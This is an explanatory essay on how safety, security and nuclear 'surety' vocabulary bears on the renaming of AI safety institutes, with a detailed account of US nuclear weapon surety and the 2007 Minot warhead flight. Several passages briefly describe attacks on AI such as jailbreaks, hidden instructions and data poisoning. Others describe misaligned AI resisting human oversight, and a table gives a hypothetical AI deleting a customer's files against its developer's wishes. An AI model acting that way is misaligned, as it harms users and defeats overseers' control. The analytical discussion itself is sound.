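# Safety, security and surety: the nuclear vocabulary and the renaming of AI safety institutes

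## What the words mean and why the choice matters

Between 2023 and 2026, several governments set up public bodies to study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and put "AI safety" in their names. Some later removed the word "safety". Britain launched its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, and the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described it as the world's first. In February 2025, a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament renamed it the AI Security Institute. The United States also founded an AI Safety Institute and has since renamed it twice. Singapore has kept "safety", both in the name of its institute and in the title of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts, uses "safety" in its title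 although its secretariat is inside the UK's AI Security Institute, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

AI safety institutes run evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do), research the risks of AI, and share their findings with ministers, companies and other countries, but they do not license AI systems. The British institute is not a regulator, does not designate any system as safe and takes no responsibility for decisions to release one, according to its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023).

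Nuclear institutions distinguished safety from security long before AI safety institutes existed. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that nuclear negotiators and treaty drafters treated preventing accidents and preventing malicious acts as separate subjects. The US nuclear weapons programme manages both, together with control over use, under the name surety. To see whether these terms clarify the AI renamings, it helps to start with an example much simpler than a reactor or a language model.

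### Fire exits and locks

In an office building, safety is protection against harm that nobody intended, such as a fire that starts in faulty wiring, while security is protection against deliberate hostile acts, such as burglary. The two can conflict, because a locked door that keeps burglars out can also keep people from escaping a fire. ANSI's *Locked Doors* uses the Triangle Shirtwaist Factory fire, which killed 146 garment workers in New York on 25 March 1911, to show how a locked door can cause many deaths in a fire.

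OSHA's *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes*, which covers US workplaces, handles the conflict between safety and security by treating the two sides of a door differently. Employees must be able to open an exit door from the inside at all times, without keys, tools or special knowledge, but a door that leads out of the building may have a panic bar that locks it from the outside only. This keeps burglars out without trapping office workers, because the two dangers come from opposite sides of the door. In a prison, both dangers come from the inside. The rules allow a lock on the inside there, but because it makes the building less safe, supervisors must be on duty continuously and the employer must have a plan for getting people out.

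Electric locks raise the same problem, and better hardware can't remove it, because somebody must decide what happens when the power goes off. FacilitiesNet's *Door Hardware Selection Must Consider Occupant Safety and Security* describes "fail-safe" locks, which unlock when the power fails, and "fail-secure" locks, which stay locked. Building codes dictate which type goes on which door.

Reliability differs from both safety and security. It is the probability that a system does what it was designed to do when it is meant to. A fail-secure lock that stays locked through every power cut is highly reliable, but on the wrong door it could kill someone. A lock that often fails open is unreliable, but it traps nobody. In a chapter of Bieder and Pettersen Gould's *The Coupling of Safety and Security* (2020), the engineer Nancy Leveson explains that when machines were simple and electromechanical,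 most accidents came from broken parts, so engineers could use the reliability of the parts as a stand-in for safety. She writes that since software entered critical systems, from around 1980, accidents often happen even though every part has met its specification, because the design itself was wrong.

The last term, control, is the most likely to mislead a reader who moves between the nuclear and AI literatures. In a building, control is a matter of who holds the master key and who may order the doors opened. For a nuclear weapon, specialists use the term "use control" for measures ensuring that the weapon can be used only when the proper authority orders it. Writers on AI mostly use the word in the phrase "loss of control", for a system that acts outside human direction and that people cannot readily correct or stop. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *AI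 Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), applies the phrase only when one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. But *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds that much of the literature never defines the control that people are supposed to lose. The nuclear sense is narrower and easier to check, because a warhead does not make plans and use control deals with the people who might set it off.

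### Did anyone intend the harm?

The usual way to tell safety from security is to ask whether someone intended the harm. Bieder and Pettersen Gould find this test in much of the academic writing on hazardous industries, and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) applies it to AI. Many cases are easy to classify this way. It is a safety failure if a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose because its training data contained an error, and a security failure if a spy copies a company's model.

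Intent matters because it changes how engineers estimate danger. Accidents of a known type tend to recur at a fairly stable rate, so safety engineers can collect data and work out probabilities. An attacker, however, looks for the weak point and deliberately targets it. Qi and colleagues note that an adversary who controls the route to a fault can trigger it every time, even if chance would trigger it only once in a million times. In machine learning, developers who want fewer accidents minimise the average loss over a set of expected situations. Those who want protection from attackers minimise the largest loss an adversary could inflict, and one successful attack can be enough to discredit a defence.

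Leveson thinks the distinction matters much less than this. Her example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme by making them spin too fast. An operator who misread the speed could have given the same harmful command by mistake. A mechanical limiter on the spin rate would have prevented the damage either way, so she thinks an attacker only adds a few scenarios to the analysis. The two positions are closer than they look, because Leveson is concerned with how to block a harmful outcome, and a physical limiter does that whoever gave the command. It does not follow that anyone can estimate how often an attacker will try, or that software protection will hold once the attacker has studied it.

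The intent test also works badly for some cases. In some, the motives are muddled. Qi and colleagues mention people who feed a chatbot hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, as happened to Microsoft's Tay in 2016. In others, an attacker tampers with a system, and the system then injures a bystander the attacker never had in mind.

The harder difficulty, which is peculiar to AI, is that the system itself may work against its developer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), sorts risks partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse the adversary is the user. In misalignment it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that the developer did not want. A mistake has no adversary, and structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault. The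 paper's definition of misalignment is broader than "knowingly" suggests, since it also covers a bias that a model has merely picked up in training. Even so, its remedies for misalignment borrow from computer security and treat the model like an untrusted employee. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), examines AI systems that resist human oversight but labels the resulting loss of control "unintentional". A footnote explains that humans did not intend it, whatever the AI was doing. The two papers therefore classify much the same behaviour differently, the first as the work of an adversary and the second as an accident.

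Bieder and Pettersen Gould also report a rival test that does not depend on motive. Under this test, safety means that the system does not harm its surroundings, and security means that the surroundings do not harm the system. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, warned that such shifts of meaning cause misunderstandings between engineers protecting the same infrastructure. The two tests often agree, but they give different answers in some cases that matter a good deal for AI.

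| Case | Did a person intend the harm? | Which way does the harm run? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a patient a wrong dose by error | No: safety | Outwards from the system: safety |
| A spy copies a company's model | Yes: security | Inwards to the system: security |
| A criminal uses a chatbot to plan a cyberattack | Yes: security | Outwards from the system: safety |
| A flood destroys the computers that run a model | No: safety | Inwards to the system: security |
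| An AI system knowingly deletes a customer's files against its developer's wishes | No person did: safety, unless the system's own aims count | Outwards from the system: safety |

Misuse, in the third row, means harm done by a person who uses an AI system for a bad purpose. It is a security problem on the first test and a safety problem on the second, so an official can move work on misuse from one heading to the other without changing the work itself.

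### How "AI safety" came to cover several things

The term "AI safety" already had a broad meaning when governments adopted it. It grew out of the writing of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that an AI more capable than people could end human civilisation. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field from their work to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others that turned the worry into an engineering agenda. The 2016 paper listed five problems: harmful side effects, systems that earn a high score without doing the job, supervision of work too large for people to check, safe exploration during learning, and coping with conditions that differ from the training data. All five can also arise in products such as warehouse robots, where extinction is not a concern.

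David Krueger, a researcher in the community worried about extinction and a founding research director at the UK institute, gives a more pointed version in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*. In his view, people adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make work on extinction risk respectable by widening it to include things like "making self-driving cars not crash". He thinks this partly worked but then caused trouble for the people who had done it. Yarin Gal, who held the same post, described his field as AI safety and did not use the label "AI existential safety". Krueger writes that the longer term had spread to counter the dilution that had seemed useful a few years before.

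This is one participant's account, and he describes other people's motives as well as events. Other sources support his account of the events. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini survey how researchers use the phrase and find that the catastrophic meaning is as old as the phrase and that an engineering meaning developed alongside it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which Krueger co-wrote, uses the narrower term and acknowledges neglecting many smaller-scale safety problems. None of this establishes that anyone was acting strategically, and the 2016 paper reads just as naturally as an attempt to find problems that engineers could start on.

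The term "AI safety" also came to cover bias and harmful content, though research on fairness, accountability and transparency had developed as a separate field, usually called AI ethics, with its own conferences. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates both AI safety and AI ethics to the mid-2010s, when companies began to deploy AI systems. According to Krueger, racial and gender bias were major targets of the early safety work on language models that talked to the public, which later made it easier for opponents to dismiss AI safety as politics. Yet Harding and Kirk-Giannini found that many AI safety researchers still treated bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal to their field. So by the time the first institutes opened, many people in the field associated "AI safety" with preventing catastrophe, while people outside it could take the term to be about offensive chatbots.

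The UK government's 2023 founding document for the institute defines AI safety broadly, as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether "deliberate or accidental", and whether physical, psychological, social or economic. Because it includes deliberate harm, this definition does not follow the intent test. The institute's first list of evaluations included help with chemical weapons, biased outputs and loss of control. The 2026 International AI Safety Report is about as broad. Its three headings, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, are misuse, malfunction and systemic risks.

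### What "AI security" meant before 2025

Over the same years, "AI security" much more consistently meant protecting AI systems from attackers. General Paul Nakasone, director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), announced an AI Security Center in September 2023. He defined its subject as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing", according to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*. Breaking Defense (2023) gives a fuller version of his definition, which also covers protection from digital attacks, theft and damage. The centre's first publication, in April 2024, gave advice on deploying AI systems securely (NSA, 2024).

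Nakasone's three verbs match quite well the attacks on AI systems that researchers were studying at the time. A system learns the wrong thing when an attacker plants false examples in its training data. It does the wrong thing when someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read, or alters an image slightly so that the model misclassifies it. It reveals the wrong thing when an outsider gets it to output private records from its training data.

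A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its own rules, and the two communities could view the same one differently. Critics of jailbreak research said that a model's bomb-making advice was too naive to be useful, so it posed no real danger. Qi and colleagues reply that the rule was a critical part of the system, so an attacker breaking it was a security failure even if nobody could build the bomb. Their argument gets stronger as models improve, because breaking the rule then gives access to better advice.

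Funding was divided in the same way. The US National Science Foundation had a programme for safe learning systems that expressly excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had a separate programme that funded defences against attacks on AI. Company documents used "safety" far more than "security". In a 2023 technical report on one of Meta's Llama models, Qi and colleagues counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security", none of the five about attacks on AI.

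The British definitions of 2023 fit this pattern. "AI security" covered attacks on AI systems and the theft of their contents, while "AI safety" included a terrorist's use of a chatbot to help make a weapon. The institute was responsible for both subjects from the start, so its original name described only part of its work.

A name can still determine what people leave out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the boundaries of a field affect which researchers count as experts and are heard by government. Qi and colleagues worry that academics will ask for "AI safety" rules, assuming these include security, while officials used to the older division write rules about accidents alone. Something similar has happened with medical devices. American manufacturers already had to manage safety risks under federal quality rules, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue separate guidance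 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and in 2022 Congress required it by law.

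## Surety in the US nuclear weapons programme

Surety combines safety, security and control over use, and is meant to avoid gaps like the one in the rules for medical devices. It is based on what insiders call the "always/never rule", under which a nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never detonate otherwise. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public Nuclear Matters Handbook, uses the phrase and acknowledges in a footnote that the US nuclear community has no universally accepted definition of surety.

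Two departments share responsibility for surety. The Department of Defense, which federal documents from 2026 call the Department of War, has custody of a weapon for most of its life. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, designs and builds the weapons, transports them to and from military sites, and dismantles them. Under a memorandum that the two secretaries signed in 1983, both departments must judge whether the weapons are safe, secure and under control, so the military, which would have to use the weapons, does not decide alone how much risk is acceptable. According to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Weapon Surety Interface with the Department of War* (2026), NNSA has a vote in the military group that reviews the safety of weapon systems, and one of its officials must agree or disagree with the safety rules the military proposes. Disputes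 that the two sides cannot settle go to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body.

### The four standards

The Department of Defense sets out military policy on surety in Instruction 3150.02, *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024). Each of the instruction's four standards specifies something to prevent.

| Standard | What it must prevent | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| First | A nuclear explosion from a weapon that has been in an accident or incident, or that a crew has jettisoned | Both accidents and deliberate acts |
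| Second | Deliberate pre-arming, arming, launch or release without a proper order | Deliberate acts |
| Third | The same steps happening inadvertently, in normal or credible abnormal conditions | Accidents |
| Fourth | Unauthorised access or actions, physical or digital, that may lead to the loss of a weapon or to its unauthorised arming, launch or release | Mainly deliberate acts, though the wording covers both |

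The first standard covers deliberate acts as well as accidents, because the department defines a "nuclear weapon incident" as an intentional act, such as attempted theft or damage, in which it suspects an adversary, criminal or terrorist. The standard therefore applies to both a lorry crash and a bomb attack on the lorry. Like the spin limiter that Leveson wanted for centrifuges, it is meant to prevent the harmful result, whatever the cause.

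The second standard applies most obviously to people who already have control of a weapon, such as a bomber crew that decides to arm one without orders. The third covers the same steps when they happen by accident, for example because of a wiring fault. The fourth is mostly about intruders and hackers, but it applies regardless of motive. Unless proper controls are in place, merely being inside the restricted area around a weapon counts as unauthorised access, so an electrician who got lost could breach the standard. None of the four standards is absolute, because the department defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event.

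Until 2024, the fourth standard was to "ensure adequate security" of the weapons, in the words of the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013). The new wording specifies which acts to stop, including digital ones. Deborah Rosenblum, the official who announced the change in the department's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, said the standards had not substantively changed since 1960. The department was replacing Cold War systems with ones that relied more on digital technology, and it wanted the standards to cover the new weaknesses.

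In September 2026 the Department of War's *DoW Issuances* still listed the December 2024 text without changes. The new fourth standard may not be in force yet. Under the instruction, changes to the standards take effect only after the department publishes new implementing rules and the armed services revise theirs. In July 2026 the department still listed the 2014 version of the implementing manual, last changed in 2021.

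The Department of Defense's instruction also requires officials making any decision about safety, security or control to consider its effect on the other two. This rule, which was already in the 2013 directive, makes surety more than a collective name. For example, armed guards protect a weapon from thieves, but a bullet strike is one of the abnormal conditions in which a weapon must stay safe, so a plan for a gunfight near a weapon must address safety too. The rule does not settle how much safety to give up for security, or the reverse. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) also requires officials to document each trade-off.

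NNSA works to six standards of its own, set out in the Department of Energy order *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026). The order uses the intent test from the previous section to separate safety from use control. Safety covers unauthorised acts by people who mean no harm, such as a technician who makes a mistake or skips a step, while use control covers those that are both deliberate and malevolent. The order requires at least two independent measures against each credible accident scenario, so that the second still works if the first fails. It also requires protective measures against malevolent acts, but does not set a number.

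### One in a billion and one in a million

The Department of Defense's Handbook gives three numerical limits for the design of every US nuclear weapon, and the Department of Energy's 2026 order repeats them. In normal conditions, which include storage, transport and wartime use up to the moment of detonation, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a plane crash, a lightning strike or a fire on a ship, it must not exceed one in a million per accident. These two limits apply before the weapon receives the signals that enable it to fire.

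If a thousand weapons each only just met the first limit, the chance of a premature detonation over their lifetimes would be about one in a million. The second limit applies to each accident, so the total risk also depends on how many accidents happen. If ten accidents each involved one weapon that only just met this limit, the chance of a nuclear explosion would be about one in 100,000. Designing weapons to meet the limit therefore has to be combined with careful handling, which keeps the number of accidents down.

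The third limit, one-point safety, concerns the conventional explosive, which in an implosion weapon surrounds a core of fissile material called the pit. The explosive must go off in a precisely coordinated way to squeeze the pit evenly. A bullet is more likely to set it off at a single point, which squeezes the pit unevenly. If the explosive goes off at one point, the probability of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The Department of Energy's order requires the basic design to meet this limit without relying on a separate safety device.

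A one-point-safe weapon can still do serious harm in an accident, because the conventional explosion may scatter plutonium. Designers can lower that risk by using an explosive that is much less sensitive to shock and heat, but it is heavier and takes up more space, so some weapons do not use it. The official definition of safety allows for this kind of compromise, calling for protection "within the constraints of operational effectiveness, time, and cost".

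All these limits suit accidents better than attacks, for the reasons Qi and colleagues gave, and the energy department's public order gives no probability for a deliberate unauthorised detonation. For use control, the order requires equipment to delay anyone trying to use a weapon without authority. A separate attachment sets the length of the delay and, unlike the accident limits, is classified. The military also tests its security with exercises in which one force attacks and another defends, but engineers would learn little from these about accidental hazards such as lightning.

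### How a weapon is meant to survive a fire

Designers meet the accident limit mostly by using parts that respond predictably without human intervention. The Department of Defense's Handbook describes how they enclose the components essential for detonation in a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Power can enter only through gateways called stronglinks. A stronglink works like a combination lock that opens for one pattern of long and short electrical pulses and locks up if it receives any other. Modern requirements call for two independent stronglinks, typically with different patterns, so that a flaw in one leaves the other working. A person must enter the first pattern, which the weapon is not allowed to store. The second usually comes from a sensor that recognises the weapon's expected path, for example by a missile's acceleration in flight.

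A weaklink is a part that the weapon cannot detonate without. Engineers design it to fail at a lower level of heat or force than the stronglinks and the barrier can withstand. Ideally, they place it next to a stronglink so that both experience the same conditions.

Suppose an aircraft carrying a nuclear weapon crashes and its fuel catches fire. The insulation burns off the cables, and current from the aircraft's electrical system reaches the weapon. The barrier keeps most of it away from the firing components. Some reaches a stronglink, but a short circuit does not produce the right pattern, so the stronglink blocks it.

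A hot enough fire will melt any barrier, but by then the heat has already destroyed the weaklink, a part the firing system cannot work without. The system therefore cannot fire even when the stronglinks fail and current gets through. The fire may still set off the conventional explosive, in which case the weapon relies on one-point safety to prevent a nuclear yield. Some weapons also have a fire-resistant pit, with a shell meant to hold the molten plutonium long enough for the fire to be put out.

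The scheme depends on the weaklink failing before the stronglink. If the stronglink failed first, stray current might reach a firing system that could still respond. A designer can choose whether an electric door lock fails locked or unlocked, but a nuclear weapon in an accident must fail in a way that leaves it unable to detonate.

### Does surety include reliability?

A weapon whose weaklink failed when slightly warm would be extremely safe but militarily useless. This is why the Department of Defense's Handbook states that "safety is not synonymous with reliability". High reliability is required only in the conditions the weapon is expected to meet in service, but safety engineers also have to consider accidents such as an aircraft fire.

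Official texts differ on whether surety includes reliability. The 2024 instruction lists "safety, security, and control", and the energy department's main order lists "safety, security, and use control". But the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety* (2020), a chapter of its doctrine, says surety contains "nuclear safety, security, and reliability programs". Aguilar, who manages nuclear surety for the command that runs the Air Force's transport aircraft, also uses reliability as the third term in *Safe, Secure, and Reliable*. The Department of Defense's announcement of the 2024 standards includes both versions. It gives the aim as weapons that are "safe, secure, and under positive control", and in it Rosenblum thanks her partners for keeping them "safe, secure, and reliable".

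Part of the disagreement is only about words. In the U.S. Air Force's 2020 text, reliability covers both whether weapon systems work and whether the people near them are trustworthy. Other texts would count the second as security or control, because trustworthy people are a defence against unauthorised use. The 2020 text also mentions code locks under safety. The LeMay Center, which develops Air Force doctrine, has since released a new edition, and the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026) names safety, security and control.

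Even the texts that leave out the word reliability include some of its substance, so the "always" half of the always/never rule is part of surety in them too. The instruction and the Air Force's 2026 directive both list "degradation of weapon effectiveness" among the outcomes that surety must prevent. The Department of Energy defines use control as allowing timely authorised use while blocking or delaying an unauthorised detonation. It also guards against "denial of authorized use", which would include a saboteur planting a flaw in a component so that the weapon failed when the president ordered its use.

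Whether reliability is a goal of surety or a limit on its other goals remains in dispute. Every code lock that stops an unauthorised detonation could also stop an authorised one. The Air Force's 2020 doctrine calls this the "usability paradox": an enemy must believe that the weapons are ready for rapid use, but one person or a mechanical fault must not be able to set one off. An officer who wants to remove a troublesome lock can call the removal an improvement in surety if the term includes reliability, but has a harder case to make if it covers only safety, security and control, and will probably have to argue from military need.

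The 2013 definition of surety covered both "accidents" and "incidents", but the 2024 definition mentions only incidents, which the department now defines as intentional. Taken literally, the new definition no longer covers an accident that causes no detonation and leaves the weapon fully effective, although the first and third standards still deal with accidents. The Air Force kept "accidents" in its own definition in 2026.

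### Defences against trusted people

The two-person rule is the main procedural defence against insiders, against whom fences, sensors and armed guards are of limited use. It requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. Each must have passed a reliability screening, know the task and be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised act by the other. A saboteur would therefore need an accomplice or an inattentive partner. The rule also helps with safety, since a partner watching for sabotage can catch an honest mistake.

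The military screens people for nuclear duties through the Personnel Reliability Assurance Program, and the energy department's equivalent is the Human Reliability Program. According to the Department of Defense's Handbook, a candidate undergoes a security investigation, a medical evaluation, and a check of their file and professional qualifications. The candidate also has an interview, in which they can disclose anything that might affect the decision. A certifying official then decides whether the person is reliable enough for the post. Evaluation continues after certification, and people who no longer meet the standard lose their nuclear duties.

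Another rule keeps people who know the most about defeating a weapon's protections away from the weapons. Sigma 14 is the Department of Energy's category for secrets about how someone might bypass those protections and cause a deliberate unauthorised detonation. Under the Department of Defense's instruction, a person with access to Sigma 14 may not serve on a two-person team that could get access to a weapon.

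If an insider gets past all of this, use control is the remaining obstacle. A permissive action link is a device that prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. Crews of land-based missiles and missile submarines need a code from outside to launch, and they receive it only after the president has authorised the launch. Some weapons also have a system that detects tampering and automatically damages critical components, making the weapon useless to a thief.

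This work depends on people as well as machines. To protect against accidents, the Department of Energy first tries to remove the hazard, then uses engineered protection. It relies on procedures only where engineering is not enough, because people can stop following them.

### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

In August 2007 the US Air Force flew six nuclear warheads across the country without knowing it. It was retiring a type of cruise missile, and crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota were removing the warheads and sending the missiles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. A B-52 bomber could carry twelve missiles, six under each wing on a rack called a pylon. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the error to a change of plan. Staff at Minot replaced one of the scheduled pylons with another whose missiles had parts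 closer to expiring. They recorded the change in the movement plan but not in the documents crews used daily. Those documents still listed the original pylon, and nobody had removed its six warheads.

Missiles with and without warheads looked the same from the outside, and Minot kept both in one storage building. Staff had once marked the unarmed pylons with placards and orange cones. By 2007 they were using a single sheet of paper placed somewhere on the pylon.

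Several groups still had to check the missiles before take-off. At the Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon, Arlington, Va* (2007), Major General Richard Newton listed five failures:

1. On the morning of 29 August, the airmen who opened the building did not examine all the pylons.
2. The trailer crew began hooking up the pylons while the inspection was still going on.
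3. The same crew did not verify what the missiles contained.
4. The munitions control centre did not consult a database that would have shown that one pylon was not ready.
5. The next morning, a member of the bomber's crew spot-checked only one pylon, which was the one without warheads.

The bomber stood on the flight line overnight. It took off at 8:40 and landed at 11:23 at Barksdale, where the missiles sat unnoticed for nine hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. The crew that came to unload them followed the procedure, found the warheads and reported them. In all, 36 hours passed before anyone accounted for the weapons, according to PBS's *Air Force Officers Fired Over Mistaken Flying of Nuclear Warheads* (2007).

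Officials reassured reporters about both safety and security. Michael Wynne, the Secretary of the Air Force, said that there was "never an unsafe condition", and Newton said that the weapons were "never unsecured". Both claims had some basis, since the warheads had not detonated and had stayed on military aircraft and airfields in the hands of airmen. But when a reporter asked whether the parked bomber had received the protection it would have had if anyone had known what it was carrying, Newton replied only that the flight line was secure.

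Control had plainly failed. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired a U.S. Senate hearing on the flight in 2008, said the Air Force had lost both control and knowledge of six warheads. Control here means more than use control, since there is no sign that anyone came close to being able to detonate a weapon. The Department of Defense's current definition includes physical control as well, and nobody can keep proper physical control of a warhead without knowing it is there.

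The flight could count as a failure of both safety and security. The U.S. Air Force investigated it as a violation of safety rules for bombers, and most definitions of safety cover an error that exposes warheads to unnecessary risk. The official definition of security includes loss of custody and unauthorised actions, neither of which has to involve theft. Using the single term surety, officials could respond without first deciding how to classify the flight. The Air Force ordered surety inspections of all its nuclear-capable units, and the Pentagon gave the wider inquiry to a standing task force on nuclear weapons surety. Those inquiries could examine storage, custody, training and leadership together.

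Newton and the Defense Science Board's task force, led by retired general Larry Welch, disagreed about how widespread the problems were. Newton called the flight "an isolated incident" and blamed inattention and weak supervision, although he also reported that standards had eroded at both bases. The task force found problems that had developed over more than a decade. The first inspection in the storage building should have taken about 45 minutes, and crews had started working in parallel to save time. The Air Force had stopped requiring signed handovers by serial number for bomber weapons, but still required them for the warheads of land-based missiles. Crews not involved in the flight were also confused about the rules, and some did not think that "verify" meant a physical check. Inspectors had missed these changes. Welch told senators that the scope of inspections had become "too thin",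 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*.

The task force's explanation is more convincing, because a few careless airmen would not explain the confusion among other crews. It also shows why motive is a poor guide to the danger. The crews took their shortcuts knowingly but meant no harm, and the shortcuts disabled several defences at once.

The Air Force relieved the commander of Minot's bomb wing, two group commanders and the head of the munitions squadron. It barred the wing from certain missions and suspended the ferrying of missiles by bomber. The task force made 16 recommendations, including separate storage for nuclear weapons and a return to signed handovers. In June 2008 Wynne and the Air Force's chief of staff, General T. Michael Moseley, resigned over this and other incidents. That October the Air Force announced a new Global Strike Command to control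 all its nuclear bombers and missiles, according to The Black Vault, an archive of government documents.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Safety and the Saga About the Missing Bent Spear*, critics argued that the reviews had missed the most obvious remedy, which was to take nuclear weapons off bomber bases. That would have removed the hazard, which the energy department ranks as the first choice, but it would also have ended the bombers' nuclear mission. The Air Force kept the mission and tightened its procedures. Three and a half years after the flight, the Defense Science Board's task force found progress but some serious remaining problems, and it recommended fewer inspections of nuclear units, according to Kristensen's *Defense Science Board*.

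## Safety and security in civil nuclear power

Civil nuclear power has no widely used counterpart to surety. Power reactors operate without a president's order, so they don't need use control, and the institutions that oversee them have kept safety and security as separate terms. These institutions use a third term, safeguards, for checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

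The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear agency, issues standards on safety and guidance on security. Its *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines nuclear safety as achieving proper operating conditions, preventing accidents and limiting their consequences, to protect workers, the public and the environment from undue radiation risks. It defines nuclear security as preventing, detecting and responding to "criminal or intentional unauthorized acts" that involve or target radioactive material or associated facilities and activities.

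The two definitions overlap because safety concerns harm from radiation and security concerns intentional acts. Sabotage that releases radiation involves both, while a burst pipe involves only safety and a theft of uranium that exposes nobody to radiation involves only security. The glossary says there is "not an exact distinction" between the terms and that safety covers harm from radiation "whatever the cause", so the agency uses "safety" to mean more than protection against accidents.

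The definition of security has also widened. An IAEA definition from 2005 listed theft, sabotage and similar offences and ended with "other malicious acts", but the current one does not require malice. A worker who props open a controlled door to avoid a long walk acts intentionally and without authorisation, so the current wording could make this a security matter. The US Department of Energy puts well-meant breaches of its nuclear weapons rules under safety, and would probably classify the propped door the same way. The IAEA issued the 2022 glossary as an interim edition because its staff still had to reconcile such differences in usage, particularly in security.

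Safeguards differ from security mainly in treating the state itself as a possible violator. Security staff guard against thieves and saboteurs and rely on the state for help. IAEA safeguards inspectors verify that countries are keeping their non-proliferation obligations. Under a comprehensive agreement, they check that a country has declared all the nuclear material it is required to declare. Their seals and cameras may help reveal a theft but are not meant to prevent one. Writers on AI, however, use "safeguards" to mean measures that stop a model from helping with harm.

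### Two conventions

Safety and security each have their own treaties, guidance and advisers. The IAEA publishes a Safety Standards Series and a separate Nuclear Security Series, which began only in 2006. The International Nuclear Safety Group (INSAG) advises it on safety, and AdSec advises it on security. European regulators also have separate associations, WENRA for safety and ENSRA for security. In 2017, WENRA's members set up a task force with experts from both fields, which produced *Interfaces between nuclear safety and nuclear security*. ENSRA endorsed the report.

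The main safety treaty is the *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety*. For security, governments adopted the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material in 1979. "Physical protection" means much the same as nuclear security, although some people take it to exclude computer security. The *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* added nuclear facilities to the title and sabotage to the definitions.

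| | Convention on Nuclear Safety | Physical protection convention, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Civil nuclear power plants on land | Nuclear material and facilities used for peaceful purposes |
| Who is responsible | The licence holder has prime responsibility for the plant's safety | The state is "entirely" responsible for the protection regime |
| Basis for judging risk | Safety assessments throughout the plant's life, updated from operating experience | The state's current evaluation of the threat |
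| International review | Each state submits a report, and the parties meet at least every three years | One conference five years after the amendment takes effect, and later ones if a majority asks |
| Information | The parties publish an agreed summary of each meeting | States must protect details that could weaken physical protection |

The two conventions assign responsibility more similarly than the word "entirely" suggests. The preamble to the safety convention also places responsibility with the state that has jurisdiction over the plant. Under the physical protection convention, states are to give licence holders prime responsibility for carrying out the protection. Both conventions require a regulator independent of the bodies promoting nuclear energy.

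Safety and security differ in practice because a company can learn how its own pumps fail, but has no intelligence service to tell it what a terrorist group is planning. The IAEA's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), usually known as INSAG-24, explains that the government typically defines a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers whom the operator must be able to defeat. The operator's duty may end there. The state must be ready to reinforce the guards against any greater threat and, if necessary, retake the plant.

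### Failure rates and assumed attackers

Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails to start once in every 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail together about once in a million attempts. A probabilistic safety assessment combines many such estimates, covering equipment, natural events and human error, to calculate how likely serious damage is and which failures contribute most to it.

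Such figures are little help against deliberate attacks, so security analysts seldom use probabilities, according to INSAG-24. They assume an attack of the kind described in the design basis threat and ask whether the defences would hold. Safety specialists work out which equipment an attacker would have to disable to cause a release, and the plant protects at least that equipment. A second pump still helps because attackers must disable both, but how much it helps depends on whether one attack can reach both pumps rather than on how often each breaks down.

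INSAG's experts presume that the acceptable risk is the same whether an accident or an attack causes the harm. The principle is reasonable because a person downwind receives the same dose either way, but it is hard to check whether a plant meets it. A regulator can compare the estimated frequency of an accident with a target, but a design basis threat describes potential attackers without estimating how often they will attack. The state can only re-evaluate the threat from time to time and adjust the defences.

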